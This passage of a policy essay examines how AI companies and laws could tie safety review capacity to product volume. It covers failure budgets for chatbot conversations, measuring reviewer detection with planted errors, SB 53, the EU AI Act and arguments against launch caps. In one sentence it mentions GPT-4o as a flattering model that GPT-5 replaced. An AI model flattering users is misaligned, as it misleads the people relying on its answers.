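A company could apply the same idea to safety. Suppose reviewers check 20,000 randomly chosen chatbot conversations each month, and the company agrees to halt launches if more than ten contain a serious failure. One month they find eight, so launches continue. Then a test with planted errors shows that reviewers notice only 40% of serious failures. The sample probably contained closer to 20, so launches should have stopped. Unless the company corrects for the failures reviewers miss, hurried review will make the product look safer and allow more launches. The company would also need a larger sample, because with so few cases, chance can easily move the count by three or four.

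A failure budget set as a percentage does not limit total harm. Ten failures in 20,000 conversations is 0.05%. At that rate, 100 million conversations a month would include 50,000 serious failures and 200 million would include 100,000, and the company would be within budget in both cases. If it capped the number of failures instead, it would have to halve the failure rate each time use doubled. This would tie safety to volume much more tightly, and it fits Naito's view that where errors do grave harm, people care about the number of errors as well as the rate. Even with a cap, halting launches would not stop people from using the existing product more.

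No major AI developer appears to have published an error budget for safety. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was based on a threshold for what a model could do, not how often its products had failed. Error budgets also suit catastrophic risks poorly, because the acceptable number of failures is zero and the first may come too late to serve as a warning.

### What AI laws and company policies require

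California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer assesses its models, uses outside evaluators and ensures that its staff comply with it. The law sets no minimum number of reviewers, testing period or budget. A developer that promised three weeks of testing would have to provide them, but it could avoid the obligation by not specifying a testing period, or by publishing a revised framework with reasons for the change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports and sets no minimum resources.

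The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and a separate article requires organisations that use such systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include time, but the Act does not specify how much. Naito points out that rules of this kind specify what reviewers should do but not how their capacity should keep up with volume.

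One provision of Article 14 comes close to a staffing rule. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Twice as many matches therefore require twice as many checks. The rule sets no minimum time for each check, so two hurried people could still approve a wrong match.

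The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about resources. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks adequate staff, money and computing power. The code also suggests 20 business days for most model evaluations. That period applies to each model and does not grow with the number of users.

Developers' frameworks mostly describe which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards follow. Anthropic's 2024 policy made one officer responsible for ensuring it had sufficient resources, but did not specify an amount. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for safety research was much more concrete, but it was never part of the company's framework, and the company could dispute what it meant. A regulator could ask for something easier to check, such as the number of launches and hours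 of review each quarter. Companies could inflate the hours with nominal reviews, so the regulator would also need results from tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors.

### The case against caps

Delay can also do harm. At the end of October 2026, Boeing had orders for 6,457 airliners, about ten years' work at that year's pace. Airlines waiting for new aircraft must fly older ones for longer or offer fewer seats. When a regulator delays a useful drug, patients go without it. A limit on launches can even make a product less safe. A simple cap would have counted the release of GPT-5 like any other, although it replaced the more flattering GPT-4o. Error budgets avoid this problem by exempting urgent fixes, but the exemption gives teams a reason to label new features as fixes.

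A cap based on reviewers' hours can also protect slow reviewers. A team that has 400 hours a month for review and spends half an hour on each case can review 800 cases. If better tools would let it find just as many faults in 15 minutes, it could review 1,600, but the cap gives it no reason to adopt them. The reviewers might prefer the slower method, because it keeps their team large and gives them more influence over launches. Setting the time per case by testing how long reviewers need to find planted errors would avoid this.

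A cap on volume also does not improve a bad check. If Boeing had kept its faulty process for recording removed parts, building 38 aircraft a month instead of 47 would have exposed 19% fewer aircraft to it each month, but each aircraft would have been just as likely to leave the factory with missing bolts. The benefit would have been much larger if staff had used the spare time to repair the process.

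A company that limits itself may also lose customers to a less careful rival, leaving the public no safer. This is a good reason to limit a whole industry, but a regulator would then need to know a suitable rate for many different companies. The FAA had its own inspectors inside Boeing's factory and six agreed measures of quality, and it still took months to decide on an increase of four aircraft. Regulators know much less about how many chatbot users or product launches a given safety team can handle.
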